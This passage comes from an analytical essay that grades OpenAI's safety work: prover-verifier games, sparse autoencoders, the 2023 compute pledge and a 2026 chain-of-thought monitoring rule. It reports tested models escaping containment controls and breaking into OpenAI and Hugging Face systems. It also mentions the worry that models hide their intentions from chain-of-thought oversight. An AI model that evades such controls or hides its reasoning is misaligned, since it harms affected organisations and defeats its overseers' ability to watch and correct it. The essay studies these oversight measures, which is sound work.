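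Some press reports have nevertheless connected the method to GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. These reports are based on a claim that OpenAI trained its models with a "universal verifier" that rates answers automatically, even in subjective areas such as creative writing. The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares to launch GPT-5, but big leaps are unlikely* repeats this claim in a summary of reporting by The Information, and adds that OpenAI also used the verifier for the model that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The article does not mention prover-verifier games. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card describes the training in general terms.

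The evidence for a connection is mostly the shared word "verifier", and the two systems seem to have done different jobs. Kirchner's verifier was deliberately weak and was meant to make the prover's writing clear. As outsiders understood the reports, the universal verifier was a capable model that looked things up to grade another model's answers. It was meant for subjects without an answer key, whereas Kirchner and colleagues needed one. None of the reports describes a sneaky prover or a reward for legibility, which are the distinctive parts of the game.

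The same guess had appeared in September 2024, when a post on the site of Weights & Biases, a machine-learning software company, suggested that prover-verifier games were the core of o1 (*Is OpenAI's o1 architecture hidden in plain sight*). The post presented this as speculation. OpenAI may well have borrowed something from the research, but these reports are too weak to support a grade of "used".

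There is also reason to doubt that OpenAI would have used the published version on its reasoning models. The game trained the prover's worked solution directly, and Kirchner and colleagues warned that any such pressure on a chain of thought might teach a model to hide its intentions. They proposed letting one model think freely and training another to turn its reasoning into a readable proof. This would fit the rule on chains of thought that OpenAI announced two months later, but no known later paper from OpenAI tries it.

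Prover-verifier games are therefore graded "studied" at OpenAI in July 2024 and have no grade there by late 2026. The departures are a good explanation, but the method also reduced performance a lot and fit poorly with the company's new policy. There is also no clear sign that the method moved to Anthropic with its lead author, Kirchner, whose published work there in 2026 was on automated alignment researchers.

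### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders are a tool for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. As a language model reads a word, it represents the text as a long list of numbers called activations. A single number usually plays a part in many unrelated ideas, so the list is almost impossible to read directly. A sparse autoencoder is a separate, simpler network that learns to rebuild the list from a small selection of features:

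activations ≈ a₁ × feature 1 + a₂ × feature 2 + … + aₖ × feature k

The network has a huge dictionary of features but can use only k of them at a time. This limit encourages each feature to represent something specific, such as rising prices, and researchers can work out what a feature means by looking at the passages that activate it.

In June 2024, OpenAI published its main paper on sparse autoencoders, by Leo Gao and eight co-authors. They trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations, but it lost much of the information in them. When they replaced the activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, GPT-4 performed like a model trained with about a tenth of the compute.

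Four of the paper's co-authors left that year: Sutskever, Leike, Jeffrey Wu and, in December, Alec Radford. Gao and the second author, Tom Dupré la Tour, stayed, and the research continued. In June 2025, Dupré la Tour and others at OpenAI studied why a model trained to give bad advice on one narrow subject starts to misbehave on many others. Using a sparse autoencoder, they found features that became more active after the training, including one associated with toxic characters in fiction and other writing. The model behaved worse when they strengthened that feature and better when they weakened it.

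Gao also worked on an alternative to sparse autoencoders. In November 2025, he and colleagues including Bowen Baker published research on small language models trained with most of their internal connections set to zero. These models are easier to understand, so researchers have less need for a second network to interpret their activations. If this approach works better, OpenAI could stop using sparse autoencoders and still be studying how models work internally.

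The grade for sparse autoencoders at OpenAI is "studied", the same as in 2024. OpenAI has not reported relying on them to approve a model for release. It has shown some interest in outside expertise by including Goodfire, an interpretability company, among the four groups in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), a programme for independent checks on OpenAI's models and safeguards.

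Sparse autoencoders are better evidence than the code reviewer that individual researchers matter, because OpenAI had no comparable product to build from them. Two of the main authors stayed and the work continued, while prover-verifier games lost most of their authors and apparently stopped. The comparison is imperfect because interpretability was already a busy field with many new researchers to hire, and it didn't require OpenAI to accept a less capable model.

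## The promise of 20% of compute

OpenAI's 2023 compute pledge was already in trouble while two of its advocates, Sutskever and Leike, still worked there. Keeping the pledge meant holding back chips from other projects for four years, so it should have depended on its advocates more than any of the Superalignment team's techniques did.

### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI made the pledge twice in its July 2023 announcement. In the opening paragraph, it said it was starting a new team and dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to solve superintelligence alignment.

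In July 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of the compute it had "secured to date", so the amount does not grow with the company. The limit was easy to miss. The South China Morning Post wrote that OpenAI was dedicating a fifth of the computing power "it has secured over the next four years", which sounds as if it includes future compute. Even Leike left the limit out when he tweeted that "20% of compute is not a small amount", as AIwire reported.

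OpenAI did not say how much compute it had secured, or whether "secured" included chips it had ordered but not yet received. It set no schedule for the four years, named nobody to check whether it kept the promise, and gave no date for reporting on it.

The team seems to have known little more than the public did about what the promise meant. One of Kahn's sources said there were never clear metrics for the 20%. According to the source, it might have meant 20% each year, 5% each year, or "1% or 2% for the first three years" and most of the rest in the fourth. The 1% or 2% was an example of a possible schedule, not an estimate of what the team received.

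Providing most of the compute late would have made some sense, because the team would have needed the most chips near the end, to run its automated alignment researcher. But if OpenAI planned this, it apparently did not tell the people who were asking for chips in the first year.

### What a fifth of 2023's compute comes to

Let C be the amount of computing OpenAI could do in a year with the compute it had secured by July 2023. On the narrowest reading, OpenAI promised a total of 0.2C over four years, or 0.05C a year if spread evenly.

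That is 5% of the company's compute in the first year, but the share shrinks as total compute grows. Suppose OpenAI's yearly compute starts at C and triples every year. The table compares the narrowest reading of the promise with two more generous ones.

| Year | OpenAI's total compute | 0.2C in all, spread evenly | 0.2C every year | 20% of each year's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | 5% | 20% | 20% |
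| 2 | 3C | 1.7% | 6.7% | 20% |
| 3 | 9C | 0.6% | 2.2% | 20% |
| 4 | 27C | 0.2% | 0.7% | 20% |
| All four years | 40C | 0.5% | 2% | 20% |

On the most generous reading, OpenAI would owe 8C over the four years, 40 times as much as on the narrowest. The words "secured to date" rule out the most generous reading, although it is probably the one most people had in mind when they heard "20% of compute".

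The tripling is only an illustration, because OpenAI does not publish its total compute, but it has some basis. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Josh You estimated that OpenAI's compute spending was growing about threefold a year. Spending is an imperfect guide to capacity, since a dollar buys more processing each year as chips improve. If "secured" included data centres that were under contract but not yet built, C was also larger than what OpenAI was running in 2023, and the company had pledged more compute.

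Anthropic made no such pledge, but its accounts suggest how quickly an amount of compute fixed in 2023 becomes small relative to a company's spending. By You's figures, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A fifth of the 2023 figure is about $87 million, less than Anthropic spent in an average day of that quarter.

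A fast-growing company therefore has a strong reason to wait. In the illustration, if OpenAI delivered nothing for three years and then the whole 0.2C in the fourth, it would give up only 0.7% of that year's compute. In the first year, when the team was asking for more, an even share would have taken one chip in twenty away from training new models or running ChatGPT.

### What the team received

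OpenAI reviewed its compute budget every quarter, and Kahn's half-dozen sources said that the Superalignment team's allocation was always far below what it had been led to expect. Researchers could also request extra "flex" compute for projects that came up between budget meetings, but the sources said that the company's leaders routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Murati, then chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not reply to Kahn.

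One source said the shortage had held up the team's more ambitious ideas. This is hard to check from outside, but the team's published work is consistent with it. Burns had told academics that the weak-to-strong experiments needed little compute.

All of Kahn's sources were anonymous. They feared losing their jobs or their vested equity, which OpenAI's exit agreements let the company take back from former staff who criticised it. Altman said he had not known about that provision and that OpenAI had never enforced it. The fear is a good reason for anonymity, but readers cannot tell how close each source was to the decisions. Still, six people agreed on the main point, and Leike had complained about compute under his own name.

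Their account does not quite prove that OpenAI broke the literal promise. The team existed for about ten months. If the 0.2C was to be spread evenly over four years, the team was due about 0.04C in that time. Even if it had received all of that, it could truthfully have said that it never got anything close to 20%. Kahn gives no figure for what the team received.

The refusals are harder to explain, because if OpenAI had meant to deliver the compute over four years, it could have begun by granting some of the requests. Other teams may well have been short of chips too, and Kahn does not report how often the leaders refused those teams' requests. But OpenAI had publicly promised compute to the Superalignment team, and the promise does not seem to have helped the team.

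The sources disagreed about when the team's trouble getting compute started. Five said it got worse after the board crisis of November 2023, while another said the team had been short of compute from the beginning. If the shortage began after the crisis, it supports the sources' view that only Sutskever had the standing to win compute for the team, and the pledge lost its most effective advocate about six months before he formally resigned. If the shortage was there from the start, even a chief scientist with a seat on the board could not get OpenAI to keep its pledge.

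Both accounts may be partly right, since a team can be short of chips from the start and have the shortage worsen later. Either way, OpenAI had fallen behind on its promise before May 2024, so the resignations cannot have caused the shortage.

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI did not settle whether the company gave one team its compute. He had instead accused Altman and Brockman of turning a nonprofit into a money-making business behind his back. An advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed his claims, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*.

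### The letter to the senators

In the summer of 2024, US senators asked OpenAI whether it planned to honour its commitment to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to AI safety research. OpenAI replied that it was still upholding the commitment but did not say how much it had allocated. It also told the senators that the pledge was "always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company", not only to one team. Altman said the same in a post around that time.

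| | Announcement, July 2023 | Reply to senators, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | 20% | At least 20% |
| Of what | Compute secured by July 2023 | Compute secured by July 2023 |
| Period | Four years | "A multi-year period" |
| Purpose | Superintelligence alignment | AI safety |
| Who would use it | The new team, with contributions from many others | Safety teams across the company |

Critics said this rewrote the promise. They pointed out that OpenAI had announced the team and the compute in the same sentence, and that people inside and outside the company had assumed the two were linked.

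OpenAI has a partial defence. When it repeated the pledge later in the announcement, it dedicated the compute to the problem of superintelligence alignment and said it expected many teams to contribute. If another group had used the chips for that work, it would have fitted the wording.

The defence does not cover safety work in general. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that the new team's research would add to its existing work on the safety of models like ChatGPT, and on problems such as misuse, disinformation and bias. If it now counted that existing work towards the 20%, it could meet some or all of the commitment without doing anything new. The change from "superintelligence alignment" to "AI safety" therefore matters more than the argument over which team the compute was for.

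The reply also did little to clear up the older confusion about what the 20% covered. The senators had asked about 20% of OpenAI's computing resources, as if the share applied to everything the company had. OpenAI accurately answered that it had committed a share of the resources "we had secured", but only readers who already knew the distinction would have noticed the correction.

### Is the pledge still on the website?

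At the beginning of September 2026, OpenAI's site still carried the 2023 announcement, including the pledge. This is weak evidence that OpenAI still considers itself bound by the pledge, because companies seldom take down old announcements, and the same page still invited people to apply to a team that ended in 2024.

ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' policies, copied text from OpenAI's safety standards on 12 May 2026. According to its record, *Superalignment Research Commitment*, OpenAI was still telling readers that it had established a Superalignment team and was "committing 20% of our compute" to the problem. That wording leaves out "secured to date", so it describes a much larger promise than the one OpenAI had made.

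If the copy is accurate, the most likely explanation is that nobody had updated the page. If OpenAI had been tracking its progress towards the 20%, it would probably have noticed that the page described a team it had dissolved two years earlier.

### Compute for monitoring after the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI put more compute into safety in 2026, though for reasons that had little to do with the pledge. In July, models it was testing for hacking skills got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

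OpenAI already had monitors that read models' chains of thought, and it ran them on many of its largest training runs and on most of its staff's use of coding agents. It had not run them on these tests, and nothing required it to. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face's systems.

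OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for any reinforcement learning or evaluation in which a model can use tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For models in the class of Astra, which was unreleased at the time, the rule also covers all other work in which the model can use tools. When the monitors raise one of the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

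OpenAI says monitoring takes "significantly more compute resources", but doesn't give a total. The best available figure comes from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, which puts monitoring at roughly 20% of the compute used for the inference (running a model, as opposed to training it) being monitored. OpenAI said it would not bill customers for this, according to Constantin's *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (2026).

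Monitoring adds 20% to the compute used by the work it monitors, a figure unrelated to the 20% of compute promised in 2023. If the monitored work takes 30 of every 100 units of compute, monitoring adds 6 units, or a little under 6% of the new total of 106. Even if OpenAI monitored everything it did, monitoring would take 20 of 120 units, about 17%.

The two commitments also scale differently as OpenAI grows. The pledge was a fixed quantity, so it becomes a smaller share of the company's compute. The monitoring rule applies to each piece of work it covers, so OpenAI has to double its monitoring when it doubles that work. In the fourth year of the earlier illustration, monitoring would use 0.2C, the entire pledge on its narrowest reading, if the monitored work came to C, which would be less than 4% of that year's compute.

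So if all safety work counts, as OpenAI told the senators, the company could meet the pledge through monitoring alone, and may have met it already. It is doubtful that OpenAI promised this in 2023. Monitoring mostly protects against the models OpenAI has now, whereas the Superalignment team was looking for ways to control much more capable ones. That distinction is now less sharp, though, because the models in the July incident were capable enough to defeat several layers of security.

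The monitoring rule is a better sign of what OpenAI will give up for safety than the pledge was. It has a visible alignment tax of about 20% on the work it covers, and OpenAI adopted it while also accepting delays. For two weeks, the company stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models intended for release, and at the end of August its largest planned training run was still on hold. Leike and Sutskever had been gone for more than two years, so they cannot have argued for any of this inside the company. A serious incident and a more capable model seem to have led OpenAI to put compute and time into safety, which its public promise had not done.

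### Where the other compute went

In August 2026, Altman told the journalist Alex Heath that the company had moved "a lot of compute" to alignment research as well as to the new monitoring systems, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter. He gave no amount, so "a lot" could mean a large share of OpenAI's compute or a large increase from a small base.

Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, reports that the share of graphics chips going to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% after the new safeguards came in, and that other models took up about 85% of the chips that the slowdown freed. For every 100 chips that had been working on Astra-class models, about 50 moved to other models.

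OpenAI was running smaller training jobs and evaluations at the time to test its safeguards, presumably on some of the chips assigned to other models, so more than the remaining nine could have gone to safety. But the figures suggest that slowing the most advanced work does not automatically free a large reserve for alignment, because the company can use the capacity for something else.

A total for safety would also depend on what OpenAI chose to count. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) described the company's progress towards an automated AI researcher and argued that such a system could also do safety or alignment research. That argument could be right, and it is close to the Superalignment team's old plan. It would also let OpenAI count part of the cost of automating its own research, which has obvious commercial value, as spending on safety.

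### Figures that outsiders could check

Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI in quantifying its safety compute. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, gives measures of the company's own research, including how it divides its compute. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its AI research and development compute in the week of 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Research and development driven by AI used about 12%.

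OpenAI's 20% was a share of the compute it had in 2023, while Anthropic's 6% was a share of the compute it was using for research and development in 2026. The lower percentage therefore doesn't show that Anthropic does less than OpenAI promised. In the illustration, a company that used 6% of its third-year compute for safety would use 0.54C, nearly three times the entire pledge on its narrowest reading. Safety's share of Anthropic's total compute would be smaller than 6%, because the figure covers only research and development.

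One week is also a short sample. If safety work uses 6 of 100 units of compute and the company then starts a training run that needs another 100, the safety share falls to 3%, although nobody has cut the safety work. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the release, notes Anthropic's warning that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so the share does not measure the company's whole effort.

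That warning also applies to OpenAI's pledge. A safety team might get more from ten good researchers than from another thousand chips, and a company could meet a compute target by running expensive experiments of little value. The pledge was still reasonable to ask for in 2023, because the Superalignment team's plan depended on a lot of compute.

Outsiders cannot yet check Anthropic's figure from what it has published. The company decides what counts as safety work and does the measuring. But it plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations the kind of access its own risk assessors have, and to let them monitor measures like these. If those evaluators could publish the share every quarter, using the same definition each time, readers would have an independently checked figure, which OpenAI's pledge never gave them.

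EconoTimes also reports that Anthropic discussed reserving part of its compute for safety work as one possible use of such measurements. Anthropic suggested this but did not commit to it. A reserve set as a share of current compute would at least grow with the company's compute, and an evaluator with access to the accounts could check whether the company was maintaining it.

The embedded assessors at OpenAI evaluate its monitoring systems, so they may be well placed to check whether the monitors run wherever the new rule requires them. But to audit the 20%, they would need the value of C, which OpenAI has not made public, and a list of the work the company counts toward it.

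### Grades for the pledge and the monitoring rule

The pledge's grade for July 2023 is "required", because OpenAI had committed in writing to supply the compute. As of late 2026, the original promise of compute for superintelligence alignment has no grade. OpenAI has not reversed it, and the text is still online, but the company has told senators that it understands the promise differently, and there is no public sign that it is tracking the amount.

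The broader version of the promise, at least 20% of the 2023 compute for safety work of any kind, still counts as "required" because OpenAI said in 2024 that it stood by it. The grade is weak, though, because keeping the promise now takes so little compute that OpenAI would have to neglect safety almost completely to break it, and nobody outside could tell if it broke the promise. On the original four-year schedule, OpenAI also has until July 2027 to deliver.

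OpenAI's rule that chain-of-thought monitoring is "required" is more specific than its compute pledge. The company has said which work the rule covers, how much compute the monitoring uses and what staff must do when it raises an alarm. OpenAI could rewrite this rule as easily as it reinterpreted the pledge, but its own researchers would be more likely to notice.
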